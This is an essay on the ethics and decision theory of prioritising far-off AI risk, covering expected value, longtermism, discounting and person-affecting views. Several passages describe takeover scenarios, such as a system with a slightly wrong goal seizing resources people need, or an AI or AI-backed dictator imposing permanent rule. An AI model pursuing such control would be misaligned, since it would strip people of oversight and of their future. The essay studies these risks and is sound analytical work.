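# Does a small chance of civilisation-changing AI deserve priority, even if it is far off?

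## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Advanced artificial intelligence might one day take control of the world from human beings, or change human life as deeply as farming and industry did. Some philosophers, computer scientists and charitable funders hold that this possibility deserves effort now, even if the chance is small and even if the event lies decades or centuries away. Their argument belongs partly to ethics and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It comes in several versions, but most of them contain these steps:

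1. There is some real chance, above zero, that AI will take over the world or remake civilisation.
2. If that happens, the stakes are enormous.
3. The stakes are no smaller if it happens in two hundred years than if it happens in twenty.
4. Something that people can do now would lower the chance of its going badly.
5. People should rank the causes that compete for their effort by expected value.

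Supporters of the argument draw two different conclusions from it. The modest one is that the danger deserves some attention, so somebody should study it and it should get a little money. The ambitious one is that it deserves priority over other dangers, including nuclear war and climate change, when there is not enough money or talent for everything. It is consistent to accept the modest conclusion and reject the ambitious one.

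### Transformation, takeover and catastrophe

AI that remakes civilisation is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the rise of farming or the industrial revolution did. Because this definition is rough and leaves room for dispute, he added a more detailed one, which any of three developments would satisfy. First, AI systems might become able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then brings on such a transition. Second, they might become able to do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Third, an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the main driver of such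 a transition.

Karnofsky left open whether such systems would be conscious, and they need not match people at everything. A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up discovery enough. The change required is still very large. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky wrote for, later published a note stressing that it meant a much larger change than people have in mind when they talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

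Nothing in that definition implies harm, and Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI to be mostly good. So the first premise combines a disaster (takeover) with an event that could turn out well (transformation). The stakes of transformation are the difference between its possible good and bad outcomes.

AI takeover is the narrower idea that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early overview by a charity evaluator, describes how this might happen. Developers give a very capable system a goal that is slightly wrong. The system may understand what they meant, but it pursues the goal it has, and in doing so it takes resources that people need to live. Humans have done much the same to other species, usually through competition and seldom out of malice. The overview also gives reasons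 why takeover might not happen. The system would need very broad abilities, and it would have to act as an agent, choosing among plans by their likely results. Tools that don't work this way might be developed first and change the situation. GiveWell's staff also thought it possible, though unlikely, that being much cleverer than humans brings only limited benefits.

The worst outcomes are called existential catastrophes, and existential risk is the chance of one. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) counted a risk as existential if its bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The damage must be permanent. Bostrom excluded a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. A takeover that people reversed after a decade would be excluded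 for the same reason.

Even a permanent AI takeover might not be an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) observes that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if machines replace humans, provided that the machines have the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that made humans matter. The same might be true of machines that felt nothing, if they went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Most people who worry about takeover do not expect it to go that way, but the claim that a takeover would cost the future nearly all its value still needs its own support.

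### Why a nonzero chance is not yet a priority

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning $500, and no other prize, has an expected value of $5. Anyone who chooses by expected value alone would pay up to $5 for it.

The probability of AI takeover can't be worked out by counting, as it can for lottery tickets, so the probability in the first premise has to be a degree of belief based on what people know at the time. Bostrom defended this use of the word with the example of the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Later physics showed that this could not have happened, but in his view it was still an existential risk in 1945, because those who had to decide could not yet rule it out. On this understanding,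 it is easy to grant that the chance of AI takeover is above zero, but this grants little, since the same is true of any disaster that nobody can yet rule out.

Suppose a future disaster that would kill ten million people has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and a research programme would lower that chance to 1.99 per cent. That reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, would save a thousand lives in expectation. The figure is the same whether the disaster would come in 2040 or 2240, provided that later deaths count as much as earlier ones and the programme would work equally well in both cases.

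If the money would otherwise sit idle, the programme is plainly worth having. But if the same money could pay for a vaccination campaign that saves 3,000 people, the campaign comes first, although nothing about the disaster has changed. Against a larger disaster that would kill eight billion people, the programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation, far more than the campaign. If the programme were then ten thousand times less effective, it would save only 80, and the campaign would come first again. The initial 2 per cent chance hardly matters, because a programme that cut the chance from 20 per cent to 19.99 would do exactly as much good as the original one. A programme's value depends on how much it changes the probability of the disaster and how much harm the disaster would do.

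Together, the first four premises establish that some effort on AI has a benefit greater than zero. That supports, or nearly supports, the modest conclusion, though effort takes resources and can backfire. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good, for instance by stirring up inaccurate press coverage that leads to bad regulation. Still, when the possible loss is vast and hardly anyone is looking into it, having a few careful people study it is a small precaution, and one need not rank everything by expected value to think it justified. Even if other problems matter more, a world with billions of people can study more than one thing.

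Priority is harder to reach. The fifth premise supplies a rule for ranking, but a rule for ranking puts nothing at the top until someone has worked out what the rivals are worth. The ambitious conclusion therefore depends on a sixth premise, which people who state the argument quickly tend to leave out:

6. Effort spent on AI now has a higher expected value than the same effort spent on other dangers.

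The usual argument for giving such risks priority, as Greaves describes it, is that the possible catastrophes are so large that reducing their probability "by even a tiny amount" could score very highly in expected value. If so, dealing with them should plausibly be among humanity's top priorities. She hedges both steps, and she is writing about existential risks in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered organisms as well as AI. These risks threaten losses of the same order, so the size of the stakes alone cannot put AI above the others. Any ranking has to depend on how likely each risk is and how much people can do about it.

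The 2015 overview, which GiveWell produced to help set its research priorities, drew only the more modest conclusion, that the risks from AI were worth preparing for. The staff did not claim that AI should take priority over anything else. They wrote that extreme uncertainty, together with plausibility and very large stakes, "favors preparing for potential risks". They had looked for good arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, as distinct from arguments that the risks would not materialise, and found little that convinced them.

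Nine months later Karnofsky did argue for priority, but on different grounds. He compared causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and how much a funder could achieve. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, and he could think of no other development as likely to change the world as much in that time, with such a gap between its best and worst outcomes. He added that if the chance were negligible, he would still have made AI one of the organisation's focus areas, but would not have ranked it so high.

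So Karnofsky thought that if the danger was far off, it deserved attention but not priority. The date mattered to his expected-value reasoning because he thought work on a technology that is far off and poorly understood "could easily be futile". He did not say that later harms count for less, so the date affected the fourth premise, about what people can do now, but not the third. In many disagreements about far-off AI, two people may agree that a catastrophe in 2200 would be just as bad as one in 2030 and still disagree about whether anything done today would affect it.

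The date also matters to anyone who discounts future benefits, and they will reject the third premise. Bostrom noted that the harm to future generations depends on whether, and how steeply, one discounts those benefits. He also gave a reason for acting early that does not depend on the date. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from an existential catastrophe, so precautions must be in place before the first one.

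### From Turing to the present

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. The mathematician Alan Turing had Butler in mind when he said, in a talk around 1951, that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control.

Turing's best-known remarks on the danger come from *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951. He said that a machine that could think might be cleverer than we are, and asked where that would leave us. Even if we kept the upper hand by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake us, which hardly anyone would deny but which does not trouble us because we suppose it to be millions of years off. He thought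 the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

This is close to the argument for attention, though Turing made no calculations and asked for no action. He seems to have accepted that a danger several million years away can be ignored, and to have thought the danger from machines was nearer than that. It is uncertain how seriously he meant any of this. His tone was partly ironic, and readers have disagreed about it since. His first audience was probably not alarmed. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found only one review of the talk. The critic disliked the idea of thinking machines because he thought it a misuse of words, but said it did not frighten him.

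The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that later writers relied on. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for such an explosion.

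Yet Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. The enormous stakes made him want faster development, although most later writers have responded to the same stakes by wanting more care. He also didn't think the machine was far off. In a passage that Vernor Vinge reproduced in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good called it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

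Few academics took the subject up, and for decades people discussed it mostly in popular books, at workshops and later on internet forums. It reached a wider public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make human beings an endangered species, and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the field its central definition and listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways in which humanity might end. Its example was a machine that we ask to solve a mathematical problem and that turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom also roughly ranked the causes of sudden extinction by probability, mainly as a basis for discussion. Although he took the danger from AI very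 seriously, he placed it fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutting down of a simulation in which we might be living.

For about sixty-five years after Turing's talk, most people who discussed the danger, with exceptions such as Good, treated it as a matter for later generations. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quoted in 2016, thought that AI might turn evil in hundreds or maybe thousands of years, and compared working on the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that people once needed strong evidence before suggesting that human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. She points out that Karnofsky spent 8,500 words defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater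 than 10 per cent.

As of late 2026, many people who think AI could cause a catastrophe expect the danger within years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work as its example of a long forecast.

The far-off version of the argument is still worth studying because forecasts in this field have failed before, and people who act on them need to know which of their reasons depend on the date. Good's machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Someone who favoured preparing for it in 1965 only because it was expected by 2000 would have had no reason left in 2001. The case based on the size of the stakes, and on the usefulness of early work whenever the machine came, would have changed little.

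## The case from the size of the future

The stakes of advanced AI can be the same whenever it arrives only if they consist mainly of something that a delay of a century or two would hardly change. In the best-known version of the argument, this is the number of people who could live after us. Philosophers who argue this way, called longtermists, hold that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now.

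### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

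If one counts only deaths, most people are right that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million more. Parfit also counted the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and survivors could carry it on. He wrote that if this possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

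Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mind the loss of happiness. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would mind losing the best achievements, which probably lie in later centuries. So one need not be a utilitarian to accept the comparison. But adding up the value of future lives causes serious problems, as Parfit knew. If extra lives worth living always add value, without limit, then some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided it and had acceptable implications elsewhere, but admitted that he had not found one.

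Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept Parfit's ethics for the sake of argument but point out that his comparison also depends on the population recovering after the 99 per cent war. In two of the three standard economic models of fertility, it may not. Suppose a war kills half the people and destroys half the machines, factories and houses. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same, parents have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population stays permanently at half of what it would have been. By the same reasoning, a war that destroyed 99 per cent of both people and capital would prevent 99 per cent of all future lives, and Parfit's ranking would be reversed. In the third model, the Malthusian one, natural resources limit the population, so it does return to its old ceiling,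 but few economists think that model fits modern fertility.

A model that projects family size over a million years doesn't deserve much trust. But the objection is a problem for anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it implies that lesser disasters would cause much larger losses than Parfit supposed, while the loss from extinction would be just as large.

### Why safety comes before speed

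If future lives matter this much, one might conclude that humanity should hurry to create them. Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with the strongest case he could make for this. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. He supposed that a very advanced civilisation could use one star to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that software can have a mind, he also estimated the loss for biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, it is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

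Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than bringing this future forward, even though bringing it forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity could. A delay loses only the period of the delay, whereas an existential catastrophe destroys everything that would have come after it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a cut of one percentage point in existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Bringing the whole future forward by ten years gains one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, and lowering the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point would match that gain.

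By Bostrom's figures, delaying an ultraintelligent machine by a year is worthwhile if the delay lowers existential risk by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point. This counts against Good's wish to see such a machine built early.

Some losses from delay are permanent, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden use the philosopher Toby Ord's figure, a loss of 2 × 10^-8 per cent of the reachable universe for each year of delay. At that rate, cutting risk by one percentage point would be worth about fifty million years of delay, which supports Bostrom's ranking. Bostrom showed how many years of delay a given cut in risk is worth, but he did not estimate how hard it is to cut risk or avoid delay. If nobody can cut the risk, or if hurrying lowers it, his comparison gives no reason to slow down.

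Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, repeated the argument without needing the stars. He assumed, with Parfit, that the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. With lives of about a century, the sum is:

- Future lives: 10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point: 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8.
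- Expected lives saved by a cut in risk of that size: 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8.

So a change in probability far too small for anyone to detect is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom called this his most conservative estimate. His largest was 10^52 lives, most of them simulated. He gave that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, multiplied it by a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and reported a result equal to 10^20 lives. His inputs give 10^30, but the error, a factor of ten billion, makes no difference to his conclusion. Many critics object here because they reject fanaticism, decision theorists' term for the view that a tiny enough chance of a great enough good can beat any certain modest good.

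Bostrom summarised his advice in a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The kind of catastrophe most relevant to AI is what he called flawed realisation, in which humanity achieves the most advanced technology possible but in a way that permanently wastes most of its value. One of his examples is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people. Such a world might be very rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. If a takeover ended like that, the loss would be on the scale of Parfit's second war.

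Bostrom also looked for support outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams saw humanity's future as a vast shared project that we owe some loyalty, and one might add a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Bostrom conceded that the priority these views give to existential risk may vary a good deal. Loyalty to the human project is a reason to pay attention to a danger that could end it, but it doesn't give us a number like 10^8 to weigh against other uses of the money.

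### What a hundred dollars buys

Strong longtermism is the ambitious claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. For this thesis, Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, cite Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2013 that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. That trajectory includes how well civilisation goes as well as whether it survives, so Beckstead's claim also covers a civilisation that lasts a very long time but goes badly throughout.

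Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the fullest attempt to estimate the value of such work in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They first address the objection that the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable, so perhaps nothing done now has any foreseeable effect in a thousand years. They answer that some conditions of the world, once reached, tend to last. Extinction is one, since humanity would not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, because software can copy itself and does not age, and such a ruler could watch everyone and suppress every rival. If the world is going to settle into one of several lasting conditions, and people can now change the odds between them, the effects of their actions will last.

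Their estimate for AI safety uses these assumptions:

1. The expected number of future beings is 10^24. They also try a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, which allows for no settlement of space and no digital minds, only ten billion lives a century for ten thousand centuries.
2. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 per cent or more over the coming century.
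3. A billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes.
4. Value is total welfare, and later lives count as much as earlier ones.

The billion dollars therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 per cent × 1 per cent, which is 0.001 per cent, or 10^-5. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers it by 10^-12. Multiplying by 10^24 gives a trillion lives. As a yardstick they take nets that protect sleepers from malarial mosquitoes, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They made similar estimates for preparing against pandemics and for finding the remaining large asteroids:

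| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. This is the closest the longtermist literature comes to a direct argument for putting AI first, so the estimate's inputs are worth checking.

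The 0.1 per cent figure has some support. Greaves and MacAskill cite surveys in which experts put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, and they chose a tenth of the bottom of that range. They cite nothing for the effect of the billion dollars. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and then give their own estimate. Even if the money prevented only 0.00025 per cent of catastrophes, instead of the 1 per cent they estimate, it would still do as much good as bed nets on the restricted estimate.

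That margin leaves plenty of room for error in the comparison with bed nets, but much less in the comparison with pandemics. Spending on AI risk comes out about 5,000 times as cost-effective as spending on pandemic preparedness. A factor of about 22 comes from the probabilities, since they put the chance of an extinction-level pandemic at 1 in 22,000 over the century. The remaining factor of 250 comes from cost, since they assume that cutting the risk by 1 per cent takes $250 billion for pandemics and $1 billion for AI. The $250 billion, which they describe as very conservative, is an upper-end price for strengthening health systems with no special focus on extinction. The $1 billion is a guess about well-targeted spending. So most of AI's advantage over pandemics comes from comparing a broad programme with a targeted one.

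Alexandrie and Eden consider a stranger alternative, in which a donor saves a life with bed nets and also gives the region one more person's share of capital, at a total cost of about $45,000. In some models of fertility, this makes the world's population permanently larger by one part in eight billion. If there are 10^24 future lives, that means 2.75 × 10^11 additional lives per $100, within a factor of four of the figure for AI. They do not recommend the scheme, and they warn against taking the number literally. But the result suggests that almost anything with a permanent, proportional effect on population will produce an astronomical figure, and that such figures are a poor guide to which cause should come first.

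Greaves and MacAskill also describe assumptions under which their case fails. If the future holds 10^14 people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and a billion dollars lowers that chance by only 0.001 per cent in relative terms, then $100 saves just 0.001 lives, far fewer than it would if spent on bed nets. They think this combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that others may disagree. They also base their argument on how neglected the field was, reporting that in 2020 the only major foundation with a key focus on it was spending under $30 million a year. Their estimate is for the next billion dollars spent at that time, so it cannot be applied unchanged to a field with more money. The philosopher David Thorstad has stressed that humanity might survive AI only to meet another catastrophe soon afterwards, and the estimate does not allow for this.

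### Two hundred years and the discount rate

On the restricted estimate, humanity has ten thousand centuries ahead of it. If a catastrophe comes two hundred years later than expected, people gain two of those centuries and lose the other 9,998, so the delay reduces the loss by 0.02 per cent. With a billion-year future, the reduction is a thousand times smaller. This is why, on the longtermist view, the date of a takeover hardly affects the size of the stakes.

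Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no direct work on AI could yet affect a takeover that far off, society could still pay for research into what would help, or put money in a fund for later generations to spend when a good opportunity came. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with part of the money locked up for two hundred years, and by 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million. To refute the argument on the grounds that nothing can help, a critic would have to be nearly certain that no useful action exists now, that none will exist later and that research would not find one.

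The argument so far treats a life in 200 years as worth as much as a life today. Many economists apply an annual discount rate r, dividing the size of a benefit or loss t years away by (1 + r)^t. At 3 per cent, a loss 200 years away counts for about 0.27 per cent of its size, and at 1 per cent, about 14 per cent.

A small change in the discount rate can reverse the ranking of the research programme, which saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and the vaccination campaign, which saves 3,000. If the disaster is 200 years away, discounting at 3 per cent a year reduces the programme's 800,000 lives to about 2,200, fewer than the campaign saves. At 1 per cent, the programme is still worth about 109,000 lives.

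The effect is more drastic for the generations after that. With a steady population and a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything that ever happens after year 200 counts for about as much as one month of the present. At 1 per cent, it counts for nearly fourteen years. Discounting therefore removes almost all of the argument's force, which came entirely from the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference, which means counting a harm for less only because it happens later.

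In 2003 Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive "some degree of time-discounting". That can be true only if the discount rate is very low or falls over time. At a constant 1 per cent a year, 10^38 people living 6,500 years from now would count for no more than ten billion living today. Spreading across the supercluster would take far longer than 6,500 years, even at the speed of light.

The reason for discounting therefore matters a great deal. Economists often write the discount rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, r is 3 per cent, of which pure time preference accounts for only a third.

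Discounting future losses because people will be wealthier makes sense when the loss is a sum of money. A hundred dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and our descendants may be rich. Parfit thought this was a good argument, but he noted that it justifies discounting for wealth rather than for time, and that it doesn't apply if our successors are no better off. It probably wouldn't apply after an AI takeover. People who had permanently lost control of the world's resources could well be poorer than we are, and the same reasoning would then give their losses extra weight.

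Civilisation might also end first from some other cause. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about an 82 per cent probability of still being here in two hundred years, so a disaster due then should count for 82 per cent of its size. This discount is uncontroversial, since deaths that never happen do not matter, but it belongs in the estimate of how many people there will be. Greaves and MacAskill's 10^14 is already an expected number, so discounting it again for extinction risk counts that risk twice.

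Economists defend the remaining term, δ, in several ways. The argument from democracy is that if citizens care less about the distant future, a government that refuses to discount is overriding them. The argument from opportunity costs is that money invested now will grow, so less is needed today to compensate for a later harm. The argument from excessive sacrifice is that a society with no discount rate could be obliged to make almost any sacrifice today for a small benefit that lasted for ever.

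Parfit replied that the appeal to democracy settles what a government may do, but not whether its citizens are right. A majority might also care nothing about foreigners killed in a war of aggression. On opportunity costs, he gave the example of a policy that causes genetic deformities. If we plan to compensate the victims, we can set aside less money now for a child born in twenty years than for one born next year. But the later deformity matters no less, and the saving is irrelevant if we never pay the compensation. An AI catastrophe is an extreme case of harm that can't be compensated, because no fund could compensate an extinct species, and it is hard to imagine a payment that could compensate people who had permanently lost control of the world.

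His best-known example is about nuclear waste. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 300 million, which is no easier to accept. If we expect someone to have found a cure for radiation sickness by then, we should say that the deaths are unlikely, not that they matter 300 million times less.

The worry about excessive sacrifice is harder to dismiss, because longtermist calculations do seem to justify enormous demands on people alive today. But discounting future harm is an odd remedy, because we can limit how much each generation must give up for its successors and still hold that harm to them is as bad as harm to us. Under such a limit, AI could remain the first priority for whatever people owe the future, but they would not have to give up everything they have for it.

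Moral philosophers almost all reject pure time preference, according to Greaves and MacAskill. Economists are divided. In a survey of specialists in social discounting that they cite, 38 per cent agreed that the rate should be zero, a view whose supporters include Frank Ramsey, Arthur Pigou and Robert Solow. Some philosophers also defend partiality towards one's own contemporaries, much as people favour their own families, though Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this could justify discounting steep enough to matter. The philosophers' case against pure time preference seems stronger when applied to deaths and other harms. But a reader who accepts a rate of even 1 per cent a year can consistently reject the case from the size of the future, and will have to judge far-off AI by what it would do to the first few generations it affects.

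### People who may never exist

Late in his life, Parfit asked an audience to suppose that we found a way to live for a thousand years that left us unable to have children, and that everyone chose it. History would end when the last of us died. He asked whether this outcome would be bad. Many people are somewhat inclined to say no, because nobody would die young and the people who would have come later would never exist to miss anything.

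That feeling is behind the most natural objection to the arithmetic above. Most of the 10^16 lives belong to people who will exist only if things go well. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and on such a view these possible people have no claim to be created. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, but no one is harmed by the empty billion years that follow. In a later paper Parfit called principles of this kind "deeply mistaken", though he added that they were "not obviously mistaken".

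The objection does not apply to everyone in the future. In his 1983 essay *The Further Future*, Parfit imagined leaving a man-trap on his land that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The child did not exist when he set the trap, but he is still to blame. We can harm people who are not yet born but will exist whatever we do.

Longtermists have used this point to give AI a special place. Greaves and MacAskill observe that a takeover, unlike an asteroid, need not leave the world empty. An AI might suppress humanity without killing it, or a dictator might use AI to make his rule permanent and want a large number of followers. In such cases a great many people will exist either way, and the takeover affects how well they live. Someone can believe that nobody has a claim to be born and still think it terrible for everyone who is born to live under endless tyranny. Greaves similarly says of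 existential catastrophe in general that people who see nothing very bad in early extinction are still likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as one. The reply works even for pessimists who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, since they too have reason to want it to go less badly.

This reply works less well for other kinds of takeover. If the machines kill everyone and have no feelings, the world is as empty as after an asteroid strike, and the objection applies in full. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the AI systems themselves might have moral status, in which case their lives would count. That depends on an unsettled question about consciousness.

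Parfit discovered a deeper difficulty. He imagined a community that adopts a risky energy policy, which is safe for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The policy changes how people live, and so whom they meet and when they have children. After two hundred years, the people alive are not the ones who would have lived under the safe policy. The victims cannot complain that the choice made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. A decision now about AI that leads to a takeover in 2226 has the same structure, so strictly speaking no particular person alive then "will exist anyway".

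Parfit was sure there was a moral objection to the risky policy, and concluded that the objection could not rest on harm to particular people. Person-affecting views can be loosened to accommodate it. Under a wide version, we compare the people in one future one-to-one with the people in the other, whoever they are, so a world of oppressed people is worse than a world of equally many free ones. A narrow version doesn't allow this comparison between different populations, and Greaves and MacAskill call it implausible for that reason. The man-trap example suggests that most people would agree with them, since it would be strange if leaving a trap became innocent once it had been there long enough to change who was born.

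For anyone who holds the narrow view, the date of an AI takeover matters. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on a person-affecting view, extinction in the near future would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He called this a very large disaster, but one in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so avoiding it would be very important without dominating everything else. His calculation covers only people already alive, the same people governments count when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety measure. On the narrow view, a takeover in 2040 would wrong billions of them, but one in 2240 would wrong none, because they would all have died by then unless medicine greatly extends human life.

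## The case from lives at risk today

Many people who work on AI safety think AI has a fair chance of killing people who are alive now, and that the methods governments already use to value safety would justify spending much more to reduce that risk. Their argument does not depend on calculations about 10^16 or 10^24 future lives, or on unusual views about ethics, but it only works if the danger is close enough to threaten people alive today.

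### Odds of an ordinary size

Critics often dismiss AI safety as a "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger promises such a huge reward that, by expected value, even a minute chance that he is honest would justify handing him your wallet. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, replied that most people in the field do not reason like this. In his example, one of them might believe that:

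1. Humanity has a 10 per cent chance of creating superintelligence within 100 years.
2. There is a 30 per cent chance that harder and earlier work would solve the problem of making it safe.
3. A team of five who spent their careers on it would contribute 1 per cent of that.

The team's chance of making the difference is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.03 per cent, and each member's share is about 1 in 17,000. People routinely accept low odds of making a difference when they vote or go into malaria research. Wiblin accepted that his numbers might be far too optimistic, that early work might do harm, and that it might be better to wait. He wanted critics to argue for those points, which they could avoid doing by calling the case Pascal's mugging. One reader objected that Bostrom's best-known sums do multiply minute odds by vast payoffs. The objection is fair, and Wiblin's reply is a better defence of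 the people in the field than of Bostrom's arithmetic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging", was just as firm in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where he refused to multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts when assessing existential risk. His main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that this is not remote if we may die of it.

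Yudkowsky thought the story showed that Fermi's number was too low, not that small chances should be multiplied by large stakes. He thought nothing in the physics of the time counted against a chain reaction, and he suspected that Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. Yudkowsky is a little hard on Fermi, since nobody had yet measured whether fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. But his warning applies to anyone who decides to ignore a danger and then picks a probability to match.

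Yudkowsky argued that if something has only a tiny chance of deciding the fate of the world, there ought to be something else with a larger chance to worry about. His position therefore does not support the view that any chance above zero is enough to justify priority. He worked on AI because he thought the danger was large, and by his own rule he would have dropped it otherwise.

A subtler form of the objection is that, although the risk is large, one person's influence on it is minute. A reader raised this in the discussion of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay which points out that people in AI safety typically put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Yudkowsky had already answered it in a note to his essay. He argued that each contributor to a large project that either succeeds or fails will always have a small share of the probability, and that this becomes Pascal's wager only if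 the whole project has a tiny chance of working.

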